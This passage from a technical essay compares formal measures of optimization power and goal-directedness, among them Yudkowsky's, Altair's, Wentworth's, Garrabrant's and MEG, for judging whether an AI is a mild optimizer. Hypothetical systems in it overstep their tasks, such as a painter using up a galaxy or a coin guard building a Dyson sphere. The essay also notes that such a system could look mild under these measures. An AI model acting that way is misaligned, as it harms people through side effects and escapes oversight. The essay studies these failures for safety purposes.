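But this works only if the ranking distinguishes the maximizer's outcome from a modest one. If the lazy agent's task is to make at least one car pink, a galaxy full of pink cars scores the same as one pink car, whereas it would score far more if the ranking favored more pink cars. The measure detects delegation only when the goal is open-ended, and designers of mild systems tend to choose limited goals.

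### Rarity and value

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong objects to the measure, asking what exactly "a million random tries" would mean and pointing out that a rare solution need not be a good one. He writes that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Some readers replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions already have a value of at least 0.99 out of 1, another 100 bits cannot help much, and a measure of optimization should be able to show that.

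For mild optimization, the objection partly supports the measure. A system that uses ten thousand extra bits of optimization for a tiny improvement is not mild, and its score reflects that. Armstrong is probably right that the benefit is small, but the danger could still be large, because the harm of the galaxy plan lies in side effects that the ranking leaves out.

Armstrong's objection about uncertain results is harder to answer. Suppose eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7. A system that has an even chance of the best outcome (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit) averages 2 bits, the same as a system that always gets the second best. If the utility of the best outcome rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes enormously better than the certain result, but both still score 2 bits because the ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed. If the utility of the second best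 then rises to just below ten trillion, the certain result becomes much better than the gamble, and both still score 2 bits.

Armstrong also considered treating every gamble as an outcome and ranking them by expected utility. The gamble that guarantees the best outcome is then a single point in a continuum. Under a uniform distribution its probability is zero, so its score is infinite. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) likewise concludes that definitions based only on rankings are quite limiting.

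A capable system with an ambitious goal can also score poorly. Armstrong compares a system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet with an otherwise identical one that wants to write it while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The first can succeed and score well. The second may get nowhere near its goal and score poorly, but Armstrong thinks it is plausibly more dangerous. A reader replied that the Andromeda goal is a smaller target, so reaching it would take more optimization power. Both are right, because the measure describes what a system achieves and reveals little about what it is trying to do. This is a serious gap in a measure of mildness, because a system that pursued its goal relentlessly but kept failing would look mild until it succeeded.

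Armstrong accepts that resources affect the score. An idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and he thinks this is correct for a measure of how powerful a system is. Tyler objected that exhaustive search, which tries everything, would then get the maximum score. Armstrong answered that this is true only with unlimited time. If someone will smash the computer in a year unless it produces something, exhaustive search will probably score zero. Tyler largely accepted this, since limits on time and memory can be built into the environment. Yudkowsky accounts for resources separately, suggesting that intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used.

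### Does the number describe the observer or the world?

Altair answers the question of the reference distribution by treating the measure as a direct application of Bayesian reasoning. We assume that no optimizer is present and ask how surprised we would be to find the system so high in the ranking. The number of bits is the amount of surprise. Needing a reference distribution is then not a problem, because surprise always depends on what somebody expected.

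He illustrates this with an imaginary planet hidden by fog. Space probes land all over it, roll a long way and gather in clusters. This surprises anyone who expected them to stay where they landed, so it counts as optimization. Once we know the planet has craters, we expect the probes to roll downhill, and the clustering no longer surprises us.

In Altair's other example, a rocket carries samples from that planet back to Earth, and several distributions seem reasonable. We could give the samples an equal chance of being anywhere in the space around both planets. We could assume that the fuel will burn, and treat all outcomes that release that much energy as equally likely. Or we could include only orbits that start at the launch site. The more we assume, the less surprising the landing becomes. Altair concludes that there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimization, because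 the measurement depends on what we want to compare the outcome against.

Garrett Baker, another participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, finds this dependence hard to accept. He argues that if the score measures surprise, learning how an agent works should make its actions count as less optimized, and an algorithm you wrote yourself should not count as an optimizer, because you already know what it will do. Altair replies that the distribution represents what we would expect without the optimizer, so knowing that the optimizer exists makes the result less surprising to us but does not change the score. He also defines optimization separately from its measure, as a system's movement up a ranking. The bits measure how much optimization has happened, much as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

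The reader who proposed the buttons didn't accept the comparison. Unlike an object's length, a number of bits depends on somebody's probabilities, and it seems wrong for a fact about the world to depend on them. The reader saw a similar puzzle in physics, where treating entropy as only our uncertainty about a system's details seems to imply that ice cubes melt because we become less certain about them. A better default distribution would help, but this reader thought finding one was the whole problem.

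Another contributor replied with the example of a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot, the room would have a 1/2,048 chance of becoming tidy. With the robot, it becomes tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits. The score is still 11 if the observer knows exactly how the robot works, and it rises if the observer becomes more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy. The contributor added that anyone who dislikes imaginary worlds can run a controlled experiment by setting up two identical messy rooms and putting the robot in only one.

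This answers Baker's objection, but the experiment still depends on a reference distribution. If the two rooms are identical and rooms without robots always stay untidy, the default probability of a tidy room is zero and the robot's score is infinite. To get a finite score, the experimenter has to vary something between runs, such as the draft from the window or whether a tidy guest comes to stay. The experimenter's decisions about what varies and how often make up the reference distribution.

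Yudkowsky's account already depends on the observer in places. He says we should describe something as an optimizer when its goals help us predict it better than its mechanism does. He calls this criterion epistemic, meaning that it concerns what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine.

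He also says that highly optimized results are strong evidence that an optimizer produced them. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that rarity alone does not establish this. If we knew that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries. So even with an agreed reference distribution, the measure is an incomplete test for hidden optimizers, because we also need to know what an optimizer would probably do.

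### Taking the agent out of the picture

Measuring against a world without the optimizer requires someone to specify that world. Armstrong pointed out in 2012 that a complete description of an outcome includes whether the system exists in it. If eight outcomes would be equally likely without the system, none of those eight worlds contains it, so none is exactly the outcome the system achieves. To compare them, someone must decide which differences to ignore when treating two worlds as the same "apart from the system". But a powerful system changes a great deal, and some of the matching worlds could never occur with it present.

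The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski has since made a more general argument, using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any single turn, but he believes that whichever turns the friend takes will lead to the airport, because the friend knows the way. We might measure the friend's optimization power by comparing this result with what would happen if the friend turned at random at each intersection, but Yudkowsky doesn't believe the friend would do that.

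To construct the baseline, Yudkowsky must therefore forget that the friend is a capable agent while keeping everything else he knows about the city and the car. Demski doubts there is a general method for doing this, though it may be clear how to do it for a friend in a car. He suspects that any algorithm would need an "agency detector" to draw a boundary around the agent before removing it. We could then use the measure to check agents we had already found, but not to find new ones.

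This argument matters less to designers, who know which system they built and can draw the boundary themselves. But they still have to decide what to replace the system with. Suppose the route has ten intersections with three choices at each, and only one sequence reaches the airport on time. Compared with a driver who turns at random, the friend scores log₂ 3¹⁰, or about 15.8 bits. If we instead remove the friend and leave the driver's seat empty, the car never moves and the score is infinite. Both baselines remove the agent, and the measure doesn't specify which to use.

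Demski proposes using an observer's honest beliefs as the baseline instead. Alice regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if, after learning Bob's choice, she would make the same choice when pursuing that goal. She doesn't have to imagine a world without Bob, but she must not already know the best choice. This test gives a yes or no answer, whereas optimization power is a number. Demski recovers some notion of degree by comparing agents. If Alice would still copy Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but would not copy Bob's after learning Carol's, she trusts Carol more. He expects these comparisons to form a consistent partial order but has not proved it, and they still depend on Alice's beliefs.

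## Measures built from utilities, and the result that limits them

Optimization power uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of three outcomes. This seems like more optimization if the outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is only slightly better than the worst. But optimization power is the same in both cases because the ranking is the same.

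A ranking also can't settle a choice between gambles, as Armstrong's comparison of a gamble with a certain result showed. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair concludes that agents therefore need utilities but optimization doesn't. Natural selection, for example, produces random mutations, some of which die out, but it never weighs one gamble against another. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, however, argues that anyone comparing optimizers will need numerical values anyway, because most interesting environments are uncertain, at least to us. The second view is more useful for mild optimization, because the car painter's two plans, with success probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999, are gambles.

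### The rate of change of expected utility

Altair had earlier tried to build a measure from utilities in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). He was dissatisfied with rankings because they don't reflect how good a system's missed outcomes were or how bad its avoided outcomes were.

He therefore looked for a formula based on how quickly a system changes expected utility. He wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization to produce exponential growth, because optimizers can use what they gain to gain more. Write E for expected utility and E′ for its rate of change. E′ alone has the right sign, but if it is constant, E grows only in a straight line. E′/E gives exponential growth but has the wrong sign when E is negative and falling, since a negative number divided by a negative number is positive.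 Altair tentatively settled on

OP = E′ / |E|

He had doubts about it, because the absolute value seemed ad hoc and the formula breaks down when E is 0.

Its main defect is that the score depends on where the utility scale places zero. For a single step, the score is the gain divided by the size of the starting value. In the car example, moving from painting at home (utility 5) to the body shop (8) scores 3/5, or 0.6. If we subtract 4 from every utility, the same step goes from 1 to 4 and scores 3. If we add 95, it goes from 100 to 103 and scores 0.03. All three scales express the same preferences. Multiplying every utility by a positive number doesn't change the score, so the measure satisfies only the scaling part of positive affine invariance.

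Altair considered whether utility might have a natural zero. Nobody would say that stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car 1,002,000. Every optimizer also needs resources, so zero utility might mean having none. This may suit a system whose goal is to grow, but it doesn't suit the painter, which has everything it wants if the car is already pink, even if it has no paint, money or power.

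One reader of *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* questioned the demand for exponential growth, arguing that it should take increasing optimization to make utility grow that fast. Two other readers developed a different formula, which subtracts the average expected utility of everything the system could have done from the utility it achieved, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the options' utilities spread around their average. The three ways to get the car painted have utilities 5, 8 and 9, so commandeering the town's paint scores 0.98 and the body shop scores 0.39. The scores stay the same if the utilities become 57, 87 and 97.

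This formula is fully invariant under positive affine transformations, but it gives every option equal weight. If someone lists ten versions of painting at home instead of one, the score for commandeering the paint rises from 0.98 to 2.59. Altair also doubted that random behavior is a neutral baseline. A car with random control inputs jerks around and hits things, whereas a car with no capability stays still.

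*What is optimization power, formally?*, an online question, describes Altair's attempt as promising but inconclusive. It argues that changes in the probabilities of different utilities reveal little about how a process has power, and calls it odd that the discussion never mentions computational complexity, the theory of how much computation a problem requires.

### Measuring from the worst outcome

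*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to add utilities to Yudkowsky's measure. His measure uses the share of the default probability that belongs to outcomes at least as good as x. The new one uses the share of the default expected utility that comes from those outcomes. Since utilities have no natural zero, it counts them from the utility w of the worst outcome:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ γ(y) · (U(y) − w) over outcomes y at least as good as x / Σ γ(y) · (U(y) − w) over all outcomes y ]

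Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, because the subtraction removes it, and a positive multiplier cancels in the division.

If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best contributes 4 of the total of 7 and scores −log₂(4/7), or 0.81 bits. The best two together contribute all 7, so the second best scores 0. This happens with any three outcomes, because the worst contributes nothing to the total. The second best therefore scores 0 whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst, so the formula fails the example that motivated it. The best outcome also scores less when it is far ahead of the others. If the utilities are 0, 0.01 and 4, the best accounts for almost all of the default expected utility and scores only 0.004 bits.

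The essay instead rejects the formula because it is sensitive to the choice of worst outcome. According to the essay, adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility can make the score arbitrarily low, because nearly all of the default expected utility then comes from avoiding an outcome that was never going to happen.

The formula is sensitive to the imaginary outcome, but not in quite this way. If the imaginary outcome has utility −1,000, the three real outcomes contribute 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, so the best scores 1.58 bits and the second best 0.58. These are almost exactly their scores on Yudkowsky's original measure. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the differences in utility between the real outcomes affect the score less, and the formula approaches a measure of rank. An impossible outcome can therefore change the score and, if it is bad enough, erase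 the information about utilities that the formula was meant to add.

Another suggestion was to measure utilities relative to the status quo instead of the worst outcome. This fails if the status quo is the default expected utility, because gains and losses relative to an average cancel, making the denominator zero.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) relates utilities to bits through codes. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions and rare things long ones. In Morse code, for example, "e" takes one symbol and "q" takes four. If a model gives outcome x probability q(x), the best code for that model describes x in −log₂ q(x) bits.

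Now imagine a model in which there is probably a house on a certain plot of land. In its code, a world with a house has a short description and a world with a pile of lumber has a long one. A builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world. Wentworth shows that we can describe any expected utility maximizer like this. Given a utility function U, choose a positive number α and define

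q(x) = 2^(αU(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^(αU(x)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of outcome x then takes log₂ Z − αU(x) bits. Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, minimizing the expected length of the description is the same as maximizing expected utility.

This appears to measure optimization in bits without a reference distribution, because q comes from the goal. It also avoids the brush-stroke problem, because splitting an outcome into several versions changes Z but not the difference in length between two outcomes.

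However, that difference depends on α. With α = 1, the body shop saves 3 bits compared with painting at home, and with α = 10 it saves 30. In the pink car case, where utility is 0 or 1, moving from a probability of 0.999 to 0.9999 saves 0.0009 bits if α is 1 and 9 bits if α is 10,000. Wentworth points out that there is a model for each positive α, and that all of them lead to the same behavior. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* puts it, the extra bits are just extra units of expected utility, so multiplying the utilities multiplies the bits. Someone therefore has to choose α, as they did the reference distribution.

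One reply is that real systems rarely pick the best option every time, but pick better options more often. The scale of their utilities could describe how large a difference between options must be before they respond to it. This would give α a meaning, but an observer would still have to find its value for each system.

The bits also don't measure how much a system narrows the range of possible worlds. One reader of Wentworth's essay imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and a utility function that assigns low utility to a randomly chosen quarter of its states. A system that reaches any other state has fully achieved the goal, yet telling those remaining states apart still takes 99.58 bits. Another reader asked about goals with no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Wentworth answered that every outcome then needs an infinitely long description, but the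 difference in length between two descriptions remains finite. The measure can therefore compare two plans, but it gives an amount of optimization only after someone chooses a plan as the baseline.

### Six conditions and the measures that meet them

In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ask what conditions any good formula should meet, rather than proposing another one. Their model is Claude Shannon's information theory, which turned a vague concept into a quantity with a standard unit.

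They assume a finite number of outcomes. γ is the default distribution, which describes what happens without optimization, P is the distribution over outcomes that the system's action produces, and U is the utility function. A measure assigns a number OP(γ, P, U), possibly infinite, to each combination. The six formal conditions are:

1. Continuity. OP has no sudden jumps as γ, P or U changes.
2. Invariance under positive scaling. OP(γ, P, kU) = OP(γ, P, U) for every k > 0.
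3. Invariance under translation. OP(γ, P, U + b) = OP(γ, P, U) for every constant b.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility. OP(γ, P, U) = 0 whenever E_P[U] = E_γ[U].
5. Strict monotonicity. OP(γ, P, U) > OP(γ, P′, U) whenever E_P[U] > E_P′[U].
6. Convex-linearity. OP(γ, λP + (1 − λ)P′, U) = λ · OP(γ, P, U) + (1 − λ) · OP(γ, P′, U) for every λ from 0 to 1.

The second and third together are positive affine invariance. The fourth and fifth make the score positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. The sixth means that if a system flips a fair coin to choose between a plan that scores 2 and one that scores 6, its score is 4. The sixth holds exactly when each outcome has its own score and a plan's score is the average over its possible outcomes. Shannon's theory has the same structure, since a source's entropy is the average information in its messages.

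Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth conditions and fails the others. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show this for strict monotonicity with three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4. One plan always produces the middle outcome, and another has an even chance of the worst and the best:

| Plan | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure | Worst-outcome measure |
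|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Even chance of the worst and the best | 2 | 0.79 bits | 0.40 bits |

The gamble has the lower expected utility but the higher score on both measures. Both measures are also discontinuous. If the utility of the middle outcome rises gradually from 3 to 4, the best outcome's score on Yudkowsky's measure stays at 1.58 bits until the two outcomes have equal utility, then drops to 0.58. Someone who agrees with Altair that optimization is only about rankings need not object to these results, because four of the conditions concern expected utility or the utility scale.

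Proposition 1 describes every measure that meets all six conditions. A measure meets them if and only if it has the form

OP(γ, P, U) = E_P[V]

where V is a rescaled version of U that represents the same preferences, has an average of zero under γ and varies continuously with γ and those preferences. In other words, the measure is expected utility under some normalization.

The proof is short. By convex-linearity, a plan's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. Call the score of outcome x V(x). The two invariance conditions ensure that V depends only on γ and the preferences, not on the particular numbers used to express them. By strict monotonicity, averaging V ranks all gambles in the same order as averaging U. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, V must then equal kU + b for some k > 0. Finally, the fourth condition requires the average of V under γ to be zero, which determines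 b. The result is

OP(γ, P, U) = k · (E_P[U] − E_γ[U])

The converse is a direct check that every such measure meets the six conditions.

A simple choice for k is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities. In the car example, the average utility under the reference distribution is 5.92, and the gap is 9 − 5 = 4. The body shop scores (8 − 5.92)/4 = 0.52, commandeering the paint scores 0.77, and painting at home scores −0.23.

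The proposition needs to exclude constant utility functions, which is a minor restriction. If U is constant, every plan has the same expected utility, so the fourth condition requires a score of 0. But if some plan scores 5 for another U, multiplying that U by 1/10, 1/100 and so on leaves the score at 5, because of scaling invariance. The utilities meanwhile approach a constant, so continuity would require the plan to score 5 for the constant as well, which contradicts the fourth condition.

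### The seventh condition

Infinitely many measures meet the six conditions, so what *Optimisation Measures* calls an impossibility result depends on a seventh, informal condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". The worst-outcome measure is weird because an impossible outcome can change it. An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach from utilities directly, much as information does for probabilities. An odds ratio is uninteresting because it only restates a probability, and the paper describes normalized expected utility as similarly uninteresting.

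They note that the multiplier k may depend on γ and on the preferences in complicated ways, so some clever choice of k might still be interesting. They describe the proposition as moderately strong evidence against that possibility, not as proof.

For mild optimization we can be more definite, because k matters only when comparing different tasks. Within one task, γ and U are fixed, so k is a single number that cancels when we divide one plan's score by another's, and no normalization can change the ratio. Suppose the car would have turned pink anyway with probability 0.001. The first plan then raises expected utility by 0.998 and the galaxy plan raises it by 0.9989, so every measure that meets the six conditions gives the galaxy plan a score only 0.09% higher. In the coin guard example, if vaporizing the coin reduces the probability of heads from 0.5 to one in a million, the Dyson sphere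 can add at most 0.0002% to the score.

We must therefore drop at least one of the conditions. A reader of *Optimisation Measures* questioned the fourth and fifth. Someone who wants to maximize expected income could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity implies that it involves more optimization, even though the robbery is harder to carry out. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, and that a difficult robbery is not very impressive if it pays badly.

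Both sides have a point, since the reader is asking about difficulty and the conditions are about success. But strict monotonicity creates another problem for mild optimization. Together with continuity, it forces plans with equal expected utility to have equal scores, even without convex-linearity. If one of two such plans scored higher, we could improve the other very slightly, or make the first very slightly worse, and the plan with the lower expected utility would still score higher, which strict monotonicity forbids. So a painter that reaches 0.9999 with a better primer must score the same as one that reaches it by using up a galaxy.

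### Garrabrant's least disturbance

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel would rather drop convex-linearity, following an idea from Scott Garrabrant. Begin with a measure of disturbance that doesn't depend on the goal and describes how far an action moves the world from its default. The amount of optimization is then the least disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well. If the system disturbed the world more than that, the excess was wasted motion and earns nothing. With the KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the formula is

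OP(γ, P, U) = min KL(γ ‖ P′), over all distributions P′ with E_P′[U] ≥ E_P[U]

Suppose an outcome is either good or bad, the default chance of a good one is g, and the system raises it to s. The least disturbance is then

g · log₂(g/s) + (1 − g) · log₂((1 − g)/(1 − s))

Raising the chance of success to 0.9 scores 2.54 bits from a default of 0.1, but only 0.74 bits from a default of 0.5. From a default of 0.99, making success certain scores infinitely many bits, while cutting the failure rate to one in a billion scores 0.22 bits.

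Under this formula, once the failure rate is small, each further tenfold reduction adds about 3.3 bits times the default probability of failure. If the default probability of a pink car is 0.001, the painter's first plan scores 9.94 bits and the galaxy plan 13.26. The coin guard scores about 9 bits if it reduces the probability of heads to one in a million, and about 19 if the Dyson sphere reduces it to one in a trillion. Unlike optimization power, this measure increases when a system relentlessly pursues tiny gains, but it barely increases when the task would probably have succeeded anyway. If the default probability of success is 0.99, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate adds only 0.03 bits.

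These results depend on the direction of the KL divergence. Garrabrant's formula puts the default first, while the KL penalty, KL(π ‖ γ), puts it second. If Garrabrant's formula also put the default second, moving from a default of 0.5 to certainty would score 1 bit, so the guard could never score more than 1 bit, and the painter's two plans would differ by only 0.02 bits. *Optimisation Measures* notes that other measures of disturbance are possible, but the choice matters a great deal for detecting an extreme optimizer.

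When a system makes things worse, this formula gives 0. The full measure therefore subtracts a second term, the least disturbance needed to return from the system's result to something as good as the default. Reducing the chance of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.1 scores −0.53 bits. This treats the loss as accidental damage. If the system deliberately works against the goal, one could instead subtract the least disturbance needed to do at least as badly as the system did, which gives −0.74 bits.

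Without convex-linearity, individual outcomes no longer have their own scores. Starting from a default of 0.5, a plan that reaches 0.9 scores 0.74 bits. A system that flips a coin between this plan and doing nothing averages 0.7 and scores 0.13 bits, less than the 0.37 bits that would be half the plan's score. The authors compare this to having entropy without a notion of information, and think it is acceptable to anyone who didn't care for the analogy with Shannon.

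They also suggest looking at sequences of steps, since the information in two independent events is the sum of the information in each. One version would require the score for going from γ to a final result to equal the sum of the scores for getting there in two steps, through an intermediate result. Garrabrant's measure doesn't meet this requirement. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 directly scores 2.54 bits, but going from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.53 and from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.74, for a total of 1.27. If two systems each did one of these steps and were scored separately, their combined score would be exactly half the score for the direct change.

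The measures compare as follows. For Wentworth's translation, the score is the number of bits that the system saves relative to the default, with a fixed α:

| Measure | Continuity | Scaling | Translation | Zero if unchanged | Strict monotonicity | Convex-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Worst outcome | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Altair | Except at zero utility | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
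| Wentworth | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Garrabrant | Except at certainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The exception for Garrabrant's measure arises because certainty gets a score of infinity if the default is below 1, however close, and a score of 0 if the default is exactly 1.

Garrabrant's measure is the most promising of these for mild optimization, but it still gives the better primer and the loss of the galaxy equal scores. The least disturbing way to reach a probability of 0.9999 leaves the galaxy alone, so losing the galaxy adds nothing to the score. The measure also depends on the default as much as the earlier ones did, since the same final result scores 2.54 bits with one default and 0.74 bits with another.

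### Dropping the reference distribution

All of these scores compare a result with a default, and the fourth condition includes γ, so Proposition 1 doesn't directly apply to reference-free measures. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't consider that case, but their proof can be extended to it, as shown below.

Suppose a measure takes only P and U as inputs. The fourth condition has no meaning without a default, so we drop it and keep the other five. As before, convex-linearity makes a plan's score the average of its outcomes' scores, the invariance conditions make those scores depend only on the preferences, and strict monotonicity makes them a rescaled version of U. So

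OP(P, U) = k · E_P[U] + b, with k > 0

where k and b adjust to the utility scale so that the score depends only on the preferences. This is normalized expected utility again, but nothing now sets its zero to the default. Constant utilities still have to be excluded. As U and −U shrink toward zero, both approach the same constant function, so continuity would force a goal and its exact opposite to give every plan the same score.

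The most natural normalization runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best:

OP(P, U) = (E_P[U] − worst utility) / (best utility − worst utility)

Painting at home then scores 0, the body shop 0.75 and commandeering the paint 1. If utility has only two levels, as in the pink car case, the score is the probability of success. The formula needs a best and a worst outcome, which some goals lack. For example, a forecaster who earns the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened has no worst score, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

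A reader of *What is optimization power, formally?* proposed a closely related quantity, regret, the difference between the payoff of the best possible strategy and that of the strategy being evaluated. The reader doubted that any definition would meaningfully fit every case, since a clock optimizes keeping time and a rock optimizes lying around. Normalized expected utility has the same weakness, because a rock scores 1 on the goal of staying where it is.

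The measure scores attainment, or how well the outcome meets the goal, and does not distinguish easy successes from hard ones. Suppose one painter works in a town where a neighbor was about to paint the car pink anyway, so the painter does nothing and the car becomes pink with probability 0.999. Another works in a town where everyone hates pink, and has to outwit them all to reach the same probability. P and U are the same in both towns, so the scores are equal. The constant string and the song also both score 1 if the system reliably produces them, though the string takes a few lines of code and the song takes a composer.

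Giving up convex-linearity as well doesn't solve this. For example, we could take minus the base-2 logarithm of 1 minus the normalized expected utility, which counts how many times a system has halved the remaining shortfall. The painter's two plans then score 9.97 and 13.29 bits. The coin guard scores about 20 bits when the chance of heads is one in a million and about 40 when it is one in a trillion. This measure registers the pursuit of tiny gains without needing a default, and in that respect it does better than optimization power, but it also gives 9.97 bits to the painter who stays in bed.

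The difficulty applies to any measure whose only inputs are P and U, whatever conditions it meets. The two towns differ in what would have happened otherwise, what else the painter could have done, and how much work it had to do. A reference-free measure of strength must take at least one of these as an input and get it from the task or the system, not from a distribution chosen from outside.

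## Reference distributions fixed by the problem or by the system itself

To tell the painters in the two towns apart, we have to compare each one with what else it could have done or with what would have happened without it. That usually requires a reference distribution, but perhaps we don't have to choose it ourselves. The task might determine it, whether as a uniform distribution, one that respects the problem's symmetries, or one that favors short programs. We could also compare the system with its own inaction or average behavior.

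### Uniform distributions and goal-directedness

The usual argument for a uniform distribution is the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes formulated in 1957. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and under this principle we choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. If we know only which options exist, we choose the uniform distribution.

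The most developed measure of this kind is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the system takes action a in situation s, and let n be the number of available actions. For a single decision,

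MEG(π) = max E_π[log₂ π*(a|s) − log₂(1/n)], over the policies π* in a set M

M is the set of comparison policies described earlier, which contains the most random policy for each attainable level of expected utility. For a single decision, each policy in M gives each action a probability proportional to 2^(αU), where U is the action's expected utility in that situation. With α = 0 the policy is uniform. As α grows, the policy approaches a perfect maximizer, and negative values describe a system that works against the goal. Wentworth's translation of utilities into code lengths uses the same family of distributions, but there someone had to choose α, while here the observer fits it to the system's behavior. Doubling every utility halves the fitted α and leaves the score unchanged.

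In the cheese example, suppose the agent is a mouse that moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8. With utilities of +1 and −1, the best prediction has α = 1, which gives the two moves weights of 2 and 1/2, or probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The mouse then scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two moves. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so its own figures are 0.19 and 0.69.)

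For a single decision, MEG has a simpler interpretation, similar to Garrabrant's least disturbance. The α that best predicts the system gives a policy with the same expected utility as the system. The score is therefore the smallest KL divergence from the uniform policy needed to achieve that expected utility. Unlike Garrabrant's formula, MEG compares policies instead of outcomes and uses the reference as the second argument of the KL divergence.

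Ranking policies instead of outcomes gives a better result for the car painter. Suppose it has 1,024 plans. One uses up a galaxy and succeeds with probability 0.9999, 127 are ordinary paint jobs that succeed with probability 0.999, and the other 896 always fail. The galaxy plan scores 10 bits and an ordinary paint job scores 3, a much larger difference than ranking outcomes gave. The coin guard also scores 10 bits if the best of its 1,024 plans includes the Dyson sphere, even though its goal is easy. But if the car painter's best plan used a better primer instead of a galaxy, it would still score 10 bits.

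MEG also distinguishes the two towns. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect. If the car becomes pink with probability 0.999 whatever the painter does, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is uniform, so the painter who stays in bed scores 0.

The score depends on how the plans are listed, as it did with the brush strokes. If an observer combines the 896 failing plans into a single option, the score of an ordinary paint job falls from 3 bits to about 0.01. The highest possible score is the sum of log₂ n over all the system's decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision, so a longer list of actions allows a higher score. A setting of 5 bits would therefore mean different things in different tasks.

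An agent's score when it delegates depends on which decisions we count. The agent in front of two buttons can score at most 1 bit, which fits the intuition that pressing a button is easy. But the lazy agent, which can start a maximizer or do one of seven other things, can score at most 3 bits. The definition also allows the observer to count the maximizer's decisions, which could make the score enormous, but the observer has to know that the maximizer matters before including it.

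The measure was also tried in CliffWorld, a small simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal at the end of a cliff edge while wind sometimes blows it toward the cliff. MacDermott and his coauthors made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four, and measured the best policy for each version. They scored it against the stated goal, and then searched for the utility function over the agent's positions that best predicted its behavior:

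| Length of the goal in squares | Score toward the stated goal | Score toward the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the stated goal fell as the task became easier, apart from a small rise at the end. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. But the agent still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal still predicted its behavior. The search used a neural network that may miss the best utility function, which is why the score it found in the first row is lower than the score for the stated goal.

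This matters for systems with modest goals. If vaporizing the coin already makes heads impossible, building the Dyson sphere does nothing more to achieve "not heads", and the guard's score may be low. A search over other goals could reveal that the guard is relentlessly pursuing evidence about the coin. Such a search must exclude utilities over the system's own actions, because any predictable policy can maximize one. For the same reason, according to the paper, we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

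A low score is weak evidence that a system is mild. The observer may have left out the variable the system is optimizing, or described it too coarsely. Two nearly identical policies can also score very differently if one different move at the start takes them into different surroundings. Random errors also lower the score sharply. In CliffWorld, a policy that acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the best action scored only 2.4 toward the environment's reward. A powerful system that explores a little could therefore look much milder than it is.

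One of the theorems shows that if a system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. An observer who measures tomorrow's state in enough detail can therefore detect a long-term goal without waiting for the result.

### What symmetry can determine

A uniform distribution has a stronger justification when the options are interchangeable. Rotating a fair die can move any face into the position of any other without changing the die. If we require these rotations to leave the probabilities unchanged too, each face must have probability 1/6. The die itself determines this distribution, however its faces are labelled.

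The coin guard has a reference of this kind. Swapping heads and tails leaves a fair coin unchanged, so each side has probability 1/2. Under this reference, optimization power can never exceed 1 bit, however large the Dyson sphere, so even a perfectly justified distribution over outcomes does not remove that limit.

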